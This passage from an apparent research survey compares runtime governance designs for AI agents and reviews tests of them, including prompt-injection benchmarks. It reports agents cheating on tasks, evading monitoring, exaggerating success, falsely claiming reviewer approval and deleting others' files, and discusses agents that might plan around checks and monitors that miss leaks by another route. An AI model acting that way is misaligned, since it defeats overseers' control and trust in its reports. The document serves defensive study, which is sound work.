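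In the five-plane design, the reasoning plane decides once, based on the delegation chain, the agent's plan, the session history, and earlier decisions. It then sends each layer an instruction. To let the email through, for example, the identity layer might issue a short-lived credential for sending mail while the network layer opens a route to the mail server. Each layer reports whether it carried out its instruction, and the system combines these reports with the original decision in a single record.

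Tallam traces an agent that summarises a finance document. When the agent selects its document-reading tool, the reasoning plane removes the agent's permission to write outside the company for the rest of the session. It also has personal details replaced with codes before the document reaches the agent. Under the same rule, the report agent would lose permission to email partners when it opened the customer records, so the email would fail whatever it contained.

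This prevents the leak but also stops the report agent from doing its job. A compliance officer's approval wouldn't help, because authority in this design can only shrink as the delegation chain grows. The sales manager would have to start a new delegation, or the system would have to return the agent to a point before it read the records. A company whose agents regularly send reports to partners would do better to leave the right in place and escalate the email to a person.

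Tallam states four invariants, which are properties the system should always have:

1. Composed authority: no layer can authorise an action by itself. The record must show that the reasoning plane approved it and that every relevant layer carried out its instruction.
2. Mediation coverage: the reasoning plane is present at every observable point in the agent's loop and can intervene there.
3. Bounded composite authority: an agent can do only what its whole delegation chain allows, and any tampering with the chain causes a signature check to fail.
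4. Evidence sufficiency: the record of each decision shows who acted, under what authority, on what data, under which policy and with what result.

The paper argues for these properties from the design's structure but does not formally prove them. The first is in tension with how the design handles delays. Network controls respond in under a millisecond, but detailed data checks can take seconds, so a company may let an action go ahead before the slower layers have reported and roll it back if one of them fails. A sent email cannot be rolled back, so the company should require every layer to report before sending one.

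Relying on one decision also means that if the reasoning plane wrongly approves the email, it instructs all four layers to let it through. The design keeps some protection because a layer can still block an action that conflicts with its own rules. Tallam's argument shows that separate approvals from the four layers are not enough, but it is not a reason to remove each layer's ability to refuse.

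### Separate monitors, one stream of events

MI9 (Wang et al., August 2025, revised November 2025) gives its components a shared context without making any one of them responsible for every decision. An adapter translates events from the agent's software into a common format, and a central processor sends each event to the components that need it.

| Component | Its role for the report agent |
|---|---|
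| Agency-Risk Index | Rates the agent's capabilities to determine how closely to monitor it |
| Telemetry schema | Records events such as reading customer data, setting a goal and calling the mail tool |
| Continuous authorisation | Rechecks permissions when the agent's goal or situation changes |
| Conformance engine | Checks the order and timing of steps, such as an approval before an email |
| Drift detection | Compares the agent's behaviour with its usual behaviour for the same goal |
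| Graduated containment | Increases monitoring, restricts the agent or isolates it |

When the report agent calls the mail tool, the conformance engine might detect that the required approval is missing, while drift detection flags nothing because the agent emails a report every quarter. An escalation controller combines such signals with the agent's risk tier and sets a containment level. MI9 therefore weakens the case for a single decision-maker. Separate components can also avoid partial context if they all receive the same events.

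The risk tier comes from the Agency-Risk Index, the rating that earlier put the report agent in the second of four tiers. Suppose the company now upgrades the agent so that it can revise its own plans and remember earlier reports:

| Dimension | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Planning 3, managing goals 2, coordinating tools 2, authority to decide 2 | 9 of 12 |
| Adaptability | Changing strategy 2, learning from results 1, responding to new conditions 1, adjusting to other people or agents 1 | 5 of 12 |
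| Continuity | Memory 2, continuing between sessions 1, tracking its state 1, building up knowledge 1 | 5 of 12 |

The new index is

(9/12 + 5/12 + 5/12) / 3 = 19/36 ≈ 0.53.

This puts the agent in the third tier, which runs from above 0.50 to 0.75. If a reviewer gave it one point less on any criterion, the index would be exactly 0.50 and the agent would fall into the second tier. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree by a point about how well an agent learns from its results. Weighting the three dimensions equally gives the same result here as weighting the criteria equally, because every dimension has four criteria, although Wang and colleagues present the two methods as different.

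The tier can have a large effect. In the paper's investment bank example, a third-tier research agent that prepares client reports goes into isolation if it tries to communicate externally. If the company copied this rule, the report agent's email would put it in isolation, and the agent might then tell the sales manager that the partner has the report. The rule suits agents with no reason to contact outsiders, so the company would need a different rule for the report agent.

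### Detecting a change in behaviour

Drift is a change in how an agent behaves while its stated goal stays the same. MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal, because an agent writing a report will use different tools from one answering a customer's question. Each baseline records how often the agent produces each type of event, which tools it uses and in what order.

MI9 measures changes in these patterns with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose 90% of the report agent's tool calls normally read data and 10% send email, but this week the shares are 60% and 40%. The divergence is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether this raises an alert depends on how much the agent's behaviour has varied in the past. For continuous measures such as response time, MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones.

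MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside information support the agent's declared change of goal. This is meant to prevent an agent from avoiding an alert by declaring a new goal. A new agent has no history, so MI9 uses a baseline from agents with similar goals or starts with cautious thresholds.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a compliance agent that starts issuing fewer alerts while its goal is still to monitor trading limits. Each missing alert may break no rule on its own, so a check on individual actions could easily miss the change. But a quiet week in the market could produce the same pattern, so MI9 treats drift as a reason for closer monitoring or human review, not as a violation in itself.

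Drift detection would probably miss the report agent's leak, because an email that contains customer names uses the same tools in the same order as last quarter's harmless email. The company therefore still needs a rule about what the agent has read and where it is sending the result.

### Checks at registration and at every step

The policy engine that Kaptein and colleagues proposed in March 2026 is built around such rules. It covers all of a company's agents and works in two phases. The first runs when the company registers an agent and when the agent starts a task. The engine checks that the report agent has a recorded owner, purpose and risk class, that its definition hasn't changed since registration, and that it is running within its permitted hours. An agent that fails these checks can't start, and the engine doesn't have to repeat them at every step.

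However, the results of these quick checks can go out of date during a task. An agent that starts five minutes before its permitted hours end could continue long afterwards, and one that rewrites its own prompt could keep working until the checks run again at its next task. A company could reduce both risks by repeating the checks before any high-risk action.

In the second phase, the engine scores each proposed action, then lets it pass, blocks it or "steers" the agent. Steering pauses the task while the engine adds advice to the agent's context, asks a person for approval or alerts someone. In the earlier calculation, the email scored 0.68 because the agent had read sensitive data and had taken 20 steps. If the company has classified the agent as high-risk and the path contains no human approval, a further policy returns 1, which raises the combined score to 1.

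Suppose a manager then approves the email. The approval becomes a step in the path, so the approval policy now returns 0. But the leak policy doesn't account for approvals and still returns 0.6, which leaves the combined score at about 0.68. If the company sends every action above 0.5 for review, the engine will hold the email again. Kaptein and colleagues expect steering to lower later scores, but it does so only if each relevant policy accounts for the new step. The company would therefore have to add a rule for approvals to the leak policy as well.

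The framework also distinguishes voluntary compliance, in which an agent can skip the engine, from enforced compliance, in which it can't act without the engine. In Kyvvu's implementation, agents call the engine before each step, but this enforces compliance only if the agent has no other route to the mail server. If an outside agent service supplies only logs, the company can only look for violations afterwards.

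One engine for the whole company is also a single point of failure. Kaptein and colleagues recommend backup copies and want agents blocked if the engine doesn't answer in time. A crash could therefore stop every agent in the company, including those doing harmless work.

### Separating permission from execution

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose the broadest of the four designs. Their August draft divides the system into a control and governance plane, which controls what may happen, and a runtime and coordination plane, which does the work. The governance plane must not report that work has succeeded, and the runtime plane must not expand an agent's authority, drop a condition or change the definition of success. An "email sent" message is therefore evidence that the email left, but not that it was allowed or that it met the sales manager's request.

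For the report agent, the process would work like this:

1. The system turns the sales manager's request into an intent, a fixed record of the goal, constraints, authority and criteria for success.
2. The governance plane looks for services that could send the report. It first rules out any that break a strict requirement, such as keeping data in a particular region, and only then compares cost and speed.
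3. It applies the company's policies. An example policy in the paper denies confidential data any access to outside networks, which would end the process here. Suppose the company's own policy allows the email with human approval.
4. The approver receives a fixed package of information, including the goal, the plan, the likely effects, the risk and the alternatives. If nobody answers by the deadline, the system follows a safe default set by the policy.
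5. The governance plane issues a directive that names the service and states its limits, the records it must keep and what to do if something fails.
6. The runtime plane sends the email and reports what actually happened. The governance plane then compares the result with the criteria for success.

In this design, every service must declare whether a request is safe to repeat, so the runtime plane can retry a failed database search but handle a failed email more carefully. If the mail server accepts the message but its confirmation gets lost, an automatic retry would send the report twice.

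The governance plane also relies on a service's declared effects to determine whether an action needs approval. If a service claims only to summarise reports but also emails them, its request could go through without anyone approving it. Sharma and Shah acknowledge this weakness and leave undeclared effects to sandboxes and monitoring during execution.

They also want the system to use its confidence in a plan or result to choose between proceeding, retrying and asking a person. A sample record combines eight ratings, such as the clarity of the request and the freshness of the data, into a score of 0.91. This is just above the required 0.90, although the rating for the model is only 0.84. The record keeps the separate ratings so that a high combined score doesn't hide a low rating. But the threshold has the same calibration problem as the policy engine's scores.

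During an outage, a local part of the system can allow low-risk actions using recent copies of the policies and short-lived permissions, while higher-risk actions wait for a full check. The report agent could keep adding up sales totals but would have to wait to send its email. This seems more practical than stopping every agent, if the company has classified the risks correctly.

### When the action is physical

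The robot framework that Qin and colleagues published in April 2026 also separates the agent from the system that governs it. The agent proposes an action, a packaged skill carries it out, and a governance layer supervises. One of the two main changes that physical actions require is that the rules depend on the surroundings. A movement acceptable in a simulation may need approval on a real robot that works near people.

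The second is that the governing system has to monitor continuous measurements, such as joint positions, contact forces and the distance to the nearest person, during the action. Blocking an email requires no further action, but a robot arm that stops halfway may still be holding a heavy object above someone, so the system also needs a way to move the arm to a safe position.

### Comparing the designs

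| Design | Where the decision is made | State it keeps | Main gaps | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-plane architecture | In one reasoning plane, which four layers obey | Delegation chain, plan, session history, earlier decisions | Finding unknown agents; rules that span separate sessions | Core of the policy engine |
| MI9 | In several monitors, whose signals an escalation controller combines | Event stream, progress through each sequence rule, a baseline for each goal, delegation graph | Supply-chain checks; records an outsider can verify; undoing actions | Prompts and scripts for a simulated evaluation |
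| Policy engine | In one engine for the whole company | A short summary of each task and a ledger across agents | Undoing actions; records an outsider can verify | Kyvvu's product, still in development |
| Agent Operating System | In the governance plane, with further checks during execution | Intended, authorised, observed and final state of each task | Finding unregistered agents; settling conflicts between organisations' policies | Experimental software for a single computer or process |

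None of the four would find the analyst's secret agent from the earlier example, because nobody has connected it to the governing system. The Agent Operating System includes "discovery", but uses the term to mean finding a service that can do a job.

The designs are easier to combine than their different vocabularies suggest. MI9's event format could supply facts to the ledger that the policy engine already keeps for rules such as the bank's information barrier. The five-plane paper gives the most precise account of delegated authority, which the policy engine largely lacks. The Agent Operating System's design covers the most requirements, but Sharma and Shah present no large-scale evaluation. Their software doesn't yet support operation across several regions, enforcement by the computer's operating system or reliable production use.

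For a company starting now, the policy engine is the closest to a usable product. Kyvvu's version works with the agent frameworks LangChain and LangGraph and with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, but it would still need additional software for approvals, credentials and repairs. The five-plane design would take more work because, according to Tallam, existing policy languages can't express everything it requires, such as rules about a whole delegation chain. The suggested route is to keep an existing policy engine for ordinary requests and build the missing functions around it.

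Large AI companies have shipped runtime controls with their own coding agents, including Anthropic's automated check in Claude Code and OpenAI's sandbox for Codex. Each of these covers a single product, whereas the four designs are meant to govern agents built with different tools.

### What about the agent's reasoning?

One objection to all four designs is that they govern almost everything around the agent except its reasoning. Suppose the report agent decides that customers' names would make its report more persuasive. A governing system may block the email, but the agent's poor judgment remains and may lead to other harmful actions that no rule covers. The earlier example of a report full of invented figures raises the same problem.

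Tallam's limit on the architecture's scope serves as an indirect answer to critics. The architecture restricts what an agent may do, whatever led the model to propose it. The governing system is therefore responsible for blocking forbidden actions but not for preventing inaccurate summaries, which Tallam treats as a problem of model quality. Tallam considered adding a separate plane for model behaviour and rejected it for this reason. The answer is convincing for the leaked email, which the company can block without knowing whether a mistake, a planted instruction or a bad goal caused it, but it doesn't help with the invented figures.

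MI9 comes closest to governing reasoning, since it records cognitive events as well as tool calls. But these events don't fully explain why the model chose an action, and Wang and colleagues concede that some outside services hide them.

The objection is most serious for an agent that plans around its checks. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't do this, which they considered reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile for an agent with long-term memory, access to its own policy scores and a goal that conflicts with the rules. Such an agent might learn to exploit the resetting of its state vector between tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5 makes the assumption harder to rely on.

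Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the engine could simulate an agent's likely next steps before allowing the current one. The simulation might reveal a plan spread over several actions, but it would probably need a language model, which would conflict with their requirement that policies be deterministic.

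## How well does runtime governance work in tests?

The papers on these four architectures contain no results from live agents doing real work. Better evidence comes from narrower systems that only check tool calls, because researchers have tested several of them with real models on the same benchmark.

### MI9's simulated logs

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. It had a detection rate of 99.81%, compared with 93.98% for OpenTelemetry, which records what programs do, and 68.52% for LangSmith, which traces the steps of language-model applications. OpenTelemetry and LangSmith were each paired with a policy engine called Open Policy Agent.

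Gemini models produced both the governance logs and the scores. A governance log normally comes from running the governing software on an agent's steps, but these logs contain the models' guesses at how the software would respond.

Wang and colleagues state that the rival tools used their public default settings and received the same records as MI9. But the method they describe has no step that runs MI9 or either rival. The 99.81% may therefore reflect how MI9 was described more than how it performs. Their prompts and scripts are public, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with the real tools.

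The mix of scenarios is also odd. It includes 111 cases of data poisoning, although the paper puts harms from training data outside MI9's scope, and only nine of privilege escalation, one of MI9's main targets. The false-positive rate is of limited use because it measures the share of alarms that were false. A company would want to know what share of harmless tasks MI9 interrupts, which the paper doesn't report, although 362 of the scenarios were harmless.

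Even at face value, MI9 blocked only 58% of attempted violations.

### What the five-plane measurements establish

The tests in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* ran real code, but only the core of the policy engine. Tallam generated 5,000 random delegation chains of up to six links. The engine computed the correct effective authority for every chain and rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a permission that the delegator didn't hold. It also passed the test of reconstructing workflows from partial records.

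The engine was also fast. With a policy of 32 clauses, decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, depending on the length of the chain, and 99% took less than 20 microseconds.

These results show that the code follows its specification, but the specification could still fail to protect people. If the sales manager mistakenly gave the report agent permission to send customer records outside the company, the engine would intersect the permission sets correctly, allow the leak, and pass the test.

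Tallam also replayed two of the paper's example attacks. In one, an agent read a confidential document and then tried to send a message outside the company, but the engine had removed the agent's permission to send. Tallam simulated the agent and the four enforcement layers. No model chose the agent's steps, and no attacker looked for another route after the refusal.

### When the rules are only in the prompt

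Johnson and Naimi (2026) used live models in *When Agent Governance Helps*. They wrote a governance procedure of about 5,200 characters and placed it before each task in CHI-Bench, a benchmark of 75 healthcare cases that agents work through with simulated hospital and insurance software. The table shows the share of prior authorisation cases completed. In these cases, a provider asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance.

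| Model | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.7-code | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 16% |

The procedure often failed to help on other kinds of cases. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed treatment requests for the insurer, it scored lower with the procedure on 13 cases and higher on 5. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 6 of 24 care-management cases without the procedure and 2 with it. Chance could account for many of these changes, because each model attempted each case only once and a gain of 16 percentage points on 25 cases is a difference of four cases.

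Shorter or more specific instructions sometimes worked better. Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, completed two of 20 cases by itself, one with the full procedure, and four with a one-sentence instruction to re-read every record it had changed. That difference could easily be luck. The effect was larger for Opus 4.8, whose success rate in prior authorisation rose to 68% when each case came with a checklist drawn from the case's own policy and published standards.

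This is only weak evidence about runtime governance. The procedure fully represented 8 of the 26 parts of Johnson and Naimi's framework, and nothing outside the model enforced it. In addition, the benchmark measured whether agents finished their work correctly, not whether they stayed within their authority.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested more directly whether agents obey a rule in the prompt. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs without any warning, and in 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more often when warned.

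### The 2025 starting points

AgentSpec, a 2025 language for writing runtime rules, puts barriers outside the model. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that a rule can stop the agent, ask a user to inspect an action or substitute a different action. The protection depends on the rules that developers write.

CaMeL changes the agent itself so that it plans its steps from the user's request before reading any outside material, and it labels data to limit where the data can go. If the report agent worked this way, an instruction planted on a competitor's price page could give it a false price but couldn't add a step to its plan that sends an email.

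CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It provides a provable guarantee against a class of attacks, but loses about one in twelve of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have finished. That trade-off is reasonable for an agent with access to a bank account, but perhaps not for one that only summarises news.

### Enforcement on AgentDojo

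AgentDojo has 97 harmless tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. Researchers combine them with planted instructions to make 949 attack cases. Progent, a system from 2025, checks each tool call against symbolic rules about tools and their arguments. *AGENTCAP* (November 2026) adds a check on where important arguments came from. For example, the system refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in an email the agent read, but would accept the same recipient if the user had named it.

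| System and model | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | 54.0% → 61.3% |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81.4% → 78.4% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points lower | 75.7% → 75.0% |

Enforcement sometimes increased the number of tasks agents completed under attack, probably because an agent that couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions went back to the user's task. The GPT-5.4 result is the most useful because GPT-4o is an old model. It suggests newer models still need protection and that outside checks can provide it without making the agent useless.

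The rows for different systems aren't directly comparable. When the AGENTCAP researchers ran Progent themselves, it stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP but completed only 68.0% of harmless tasks. In that test, a language model wrote Progent's rules for each task, while the researchers wrote AGENTCAP's rules by hand after reading the benchmark's tools and task descriptions. The gap in completed tasks may therefore reflect how well informed the rule writer was more than how good either system is. A company couldn't read its employees' future requests before writing its rules, as the researchers could with the benchmark's tasks.

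These results also depend on both the outside checks and the model's own resistance to planted instructions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) separates the two by assuming that an attacker already controls the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's call. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 609 combinations of tasks and attacks. In 14 of those 18, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task, such as changing a scheduled payment during a task that also involved changing payments. A rule that permits a type of action can't distinguish the attacker's change from the user's, so the check has to examine the details of the payment.

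### What counts as a successful attack

AgentDojo scores attacks automatically, and it can count failed attacks as successful or miss ones that succeeded. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, compared the benchmark's results with the calls that had run. With a Llama model as the agent, the benchmark counted 10.5% of attacks in the Slack tasks as successful, but none of those attacks had run a harmful call. Some only required the agent to write something, and in others the benchmark counted a call that the system had refused.

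The benchmark also missed some harm. In the banking tasks, planted instructions diverted payments to people the user had paid before. In nine of the Llama model's office tasks, the agent deleted something on the attacker's orders. Neither counted towards the attack rate, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean the attacks did no harm.

Singh and Srinivasa avoided this problem by examining the files and messages that reached their destination. Their coding agent had to upload a status report from a sandbox without network access. With the sandbox alone, the researchers observed no harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. Adding a separate program that sent approved requests on the agent's behalf restored the uploads. However, the program also delivered secrets to the approved address, because it checked only where a message was going and not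 what it contained.

The researchers then allowed only messages that exactly matched an approved text. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both harmless reports because their formatting was slightly different. A version that ignored formatting differences let the harmless reports through and still stopped the attacks. These final tests totaled only 16 runs and used one small model, so they illustrate the problem without measuring how common it is. They also show why a log of blocked calls is poor evidence of safety, since it can record a refusal on one route while the data leaves by another.

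### Harmless work that gets blocked

A system can achieve a low attack rate simply by interfering with most of what the agent does. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small language model judged each tool call and reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 of 949, but it intervened in 78% of the calls. In the office tasks, the judge lowered task completion from 26.4% to 16.3% without preventing any attacks, since none had succeeded without it.

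Fixed rules can also raise many false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to recorded AgentDojo runs, and at least one rule fired on 10 of 46 harmless office runs. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless tasks a day would get false alarms on about 217 of them. The sample is small, so this estimate is rough. A detection rate still means little by itself, because almost all the alarms will be false if real attacks are rare.

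One mistaken refusal may also lead to others. AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8, drops by 30% after a refusal, to 0.56, and recovers slowly after normal actions. The sample banking policy requires 0.8 for a payment, so under the default settings the agent would need about 79 normal actions before it could make a payment again. Three refusals in a row would isolate it. These penalties are sensible if the agent is under attack, but they would disrupt legitimate work if a badly written rule caused the refusals.

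Enforcement can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small fixed checks that compare a proposed action with the current state of a database. The checks blocked forbidden changes that would have made the task impossible to complete. This benefit is most likely when the rules define what counts as correct work, as a refund limit does, and is absent when they only protect outsiders.

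The checks themselves add negligible delay compared with the time an agent's action normally takes. Each AGENTCAP check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues measured less than 10 milliseconds for AgenticRei on a single machine, most of it spent passing messages between programs. These measurements exclude the slower parts of governance, which are detailed inspection of data, judgments by a second language model and human approval.

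### How much the model matters

Outside checks have to catch far more cheating from some agents than from others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

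| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If a company gave 1,000 equally tempting tasks to each model, it would expect about 8 cases of cheating from the first and 628 from the last. A check that stopped 95% of them would leave less than one case from the first model and about 31 from the last. The three Google models also differ widely, so a company can't judge a model by its developer and should repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

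The tracker is only a rough guide to how much enforcement an agent needs. Permissions could have protected the other team's file, but they wouldn't stop an agent from meeting a target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how it classifies borderline cases.

Other tests of the same developers' models gave different results. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cybersecurity challenges, with 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. These models were older and the tasks harder than in Gray Swan's tests, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. AISI also found that when it asked models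 about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. A company therefore can't rely on an agent's own reports of its violations in place of outside checks.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. Tests of single agents may therefore understate the need for enforcement in teams.

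The outside checks may work better with some models than with others. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), enforcement reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo tasks to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and a Claude Haiku model. For Grok-4, it reduced them only from 76.8% to 47.3%, because the audit raised warnings in a form that the enforcing software couldn't read. Systems that act on structured tool calls should be less prone to this fault than those that interpret text.

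### What a convincing test would need

A test of runtime governance first needs a live agent that can respond to a refusal. A recorded run can show that a rule would have raised an alarm, but not whether the agent would then have finished its task another way or looked for a way around the rule. The test should include several current models with different rates of misconduct. Whoever writes the policies should know the company's systems but not the test tasks.

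Tests should also let attackers adapt. Most of these tests used a fixed list of planted instructions, while a real attacker can study the defence and try again. Kekatos and colleagues' rule about known payees, for example, worked well until the researchers planted a false account record. AGENTCAP leaves adaptive attackers to future work. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who attack models in public competitions, and a similar competition against a complete governing system would be a much harder test than a fixed list.

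Showing that a failure is rare also takes many runs. If no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. AGENTCAP's result of zero in 949 attempts is therefore compatible with a success rate of about 0.3%, even for attacks like those in the benchmark. The uncertainty is larger than this because many of the 949 cases share the same task or the same planted instruction.

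Tests should measure the drawbacks of runtime governance as carefully as its resistance to attacks. Tallam proposes measuring how often the system blocks legitimate actions, how often it refers a decision to a person, and how much delay it adds. Tests should also compare the system with ordinary access control, content filters and a system like CaMeL, because it is easy to do better than an unprotected agent.

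Tallam's list also includes the share of intended uses that a company would run in production with the governing system in place. Companies care about this, but it is a poor measure of how well the system works. Tallam assumes that regulated companies would hardly ever deploy an ungoverned agent, so almost any governing system scores high by comparison. A system that made managers feel safe without protecting them would also score high.

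None of the enforcement results above comes from agents at work in a company. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often coding agents misbehave in real use, but did not test whether a governing system would have stopped them. Of 8,600 real sessions, about 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and about 2% contained severe exaggerations of success. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation.

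A company could test its governing system by first running it in log-only mode, then turning on enforcement for a random half of its teams. It could compare harm, unfinished work and requests for approval between the two halves. The agents' own reports wouldn't be enough, because some agents in Zhang's study falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. The company would have to count the changes in the systems its agents had used.

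## How do the requirements depend on and limit one another?

Some requirements are useless without others, and some make others harder to meet, so a company can't treat them as a checklist. An agent that pays suppliers might read invoices from an inbox, look up each supplier in the company's accounts and tell the bank to pay.

### What each requirement depends on

Control depends on both identity and context. A €10,000 limit on an agent does nothing if the agent can pass itself off as the payroll agent, which has a higher limit. The governing system also needs enough context, such as whether the account number came from the company's own records or from an email.

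Some of that context lies outside the agent's own path. If several agents pay from one monthly budget, no single agent's path contains the total spent. The agents need a shared ledger and rules for updating it, so context across agents depends on coordination.

Human approval depends on context that a person can read. Reid and colleagues note that agents may be able to plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people can't follow. This could make readable context harder to provide. A company can require a plain-language justification with each request, but the justification may not match the agent's reasoning.

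A record can include only the actions that pass through the enforcement point. If the payments agent also holds the bank password, it can make payments without asking permission, and the ledger will omit them even if every entry is correctly signed.

All the other requirements depend on discovery and supply-chain checks. A company cannot apply them to an agent it has not found. If a component changes, the company identifies, authorises and records an agent that is different from the one it approved.

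A company doesn't have to build everything in this order. For agents already in use, Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* recommends starting with a check just before each action, because every agent framework allows one there, and then adding checks at earlier stages. This is sensible, provided the company also takes the bank password away from the agent.

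Each dependency also lets a failure in one requirement spread to another. Oswal and Cadeddu prevent this for one part of discovery in Aurite's system. The system refuses an undefined action before it records the attempt, so if the recorder breaks, the system loses some information but doesn't block any other action. Other requirements are harder to separate.

### More context means more disclosure

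Any payment data the policy engine uses has to leave the agent's environment, and it may end up in a ledger from which nobody can delete it. This reduces the privacy of the suppliers and employees whose details the data includes.

Refusing every action that no policy permits doesn't limit the data that leaves the agent's environment for use in policies. In an example from *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, an administrator reclassifies email subject lines so that policies can use them, and from then on every subject line leaves the environment.

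The proposed remedy sorts the fields of each request into three tiers:

- Fields that a policy may need and that identify nobody, such as the number of attachments, leave unchanged.
- Fields that a policy may need but that identify someone leave only in a reduced form. The policy engine learns whether a payee is on the approved list, but not who the payee is.
- Fields that no policy needs, such as a payment memo, never leave.

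Of the 19 fields in Aurite's reference set, the agent's software sends 11 unchanged, sends six in reduced form and withholds two. It hashes the complete request before removing anything, and the ledger stores the hash. An auditor who later obtains the payment details can check them against the hash, and the company can reclassify a field without invalidating old entries.

Protecting personal details makes policies less precise. The system drops file names because they often contain such details, so a rule can restrict an agent to a folder but not to one type of file within it. The governing system also has to rely on the agent's software to hash the real request. The hash may not hide a simple payment, because someone who can read the ledger and knows the company's suppliers could hash likely payments until one matched, unless the request contained something unpredictable.

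Reduced fields also conflict with human approval. A manager can't judge a payment from "known payee: no" alone, because she needs the name, the account and the invoice. The company could show her these inside its own environment and send the governing system only her decision and a hash of the payment she saw.

Customers of Aurite's system can limit what their software discloses. A central administrator can tighten this limit but not loosen it. The limit is off by default.

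Coordination between agents creates a similar problem. Reid and colleagues note that agents told to keep something private often reveal it by being helpful, for example by explaining why their user can't make a meeting. Filtering each message only partly solves this, because the other side can draw conclusions from a series of refusals and concessions.

### Recording before or after the action

A signed chain of records delays decisions, because each entry needs the hash of the one before it. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest saving each decision to a durable queue, answering the agent, and signing the entry shortly afterwards. They call this a security decision, because until the entry is signed, someone could alter it without breaking a signature.

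Saving the decision late is riskier because a crash can then erase it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a governing system that saves each decision before answering the agent. Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of it in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached an agent was in the record. Shaw then let the database confirm each save before writing it to disk. Crashes erased seven decisions that agents had already received, at least one in each of five runs, and the shortened chains still passed verification.

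Saving first took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the system wasn't busy. One customer could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second before more than 1% of them took over half a second. This limit exists because each customer's chain accepts only one entry at a time. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so the figure is only a rough guide. At that rate, one customer could run about 290 agents that each act every five seconds, or only five that each act ten times a second.

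Many companies could therefore save every decision first without reaching the limit. A company that did reach it could save entries in batches or divide its agents among several chains, but using several chains would make it harder to prove the order of actions recorded in different ones.

Even a complete record of decisions doesn't show whether the actions happened. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's two-second deadline, and another 287 requests got no answer even though the system had recorded a decision. A payment marked "allowed" in the ledger may therefore never have happened, so an auditor also needs the bank's records.

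A detailed record also contains the data it is meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping basic facts about each decision where auditors can easily read them, and keeping the content of each step under stricter controls, for use in investigating incidents. If the ledger held only a hash of that content, the company could delete the content later without breaking the ledger's hash chain. But auditors could then no longer recompute the decision, so the company has to choose between deleting personal data early and being able to check old decisions.

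### When the governing system stops working

When a fail-closed system goes down, every agent it governs has to stop. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this drawback because a system that lets actions through during a fault protects the company only when nothing is wrong. They conclude that the governing system has to be as reliable as the most critical agent it governs.

Keeping a control system available is difficult when it has several parts. Oathpost needs its own server, a database, a store for counters and a policy engine. If each worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, at least one would be down for about 35 hours a year. Agents set to fail closed could not act during those hours.

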